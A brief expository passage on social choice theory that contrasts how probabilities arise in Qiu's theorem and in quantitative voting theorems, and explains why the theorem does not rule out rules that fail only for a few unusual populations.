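The probabilities in Qiu's theorem come from sampling a fixed population, while those in the quantitative theorems come from drawing the voters' rankings at random. Qiu's conditions must hold for every population, so the theorem doesn't exclude a rule that breaks them only for a few unusual populations. Excluding such a rule would require a quantitative version.
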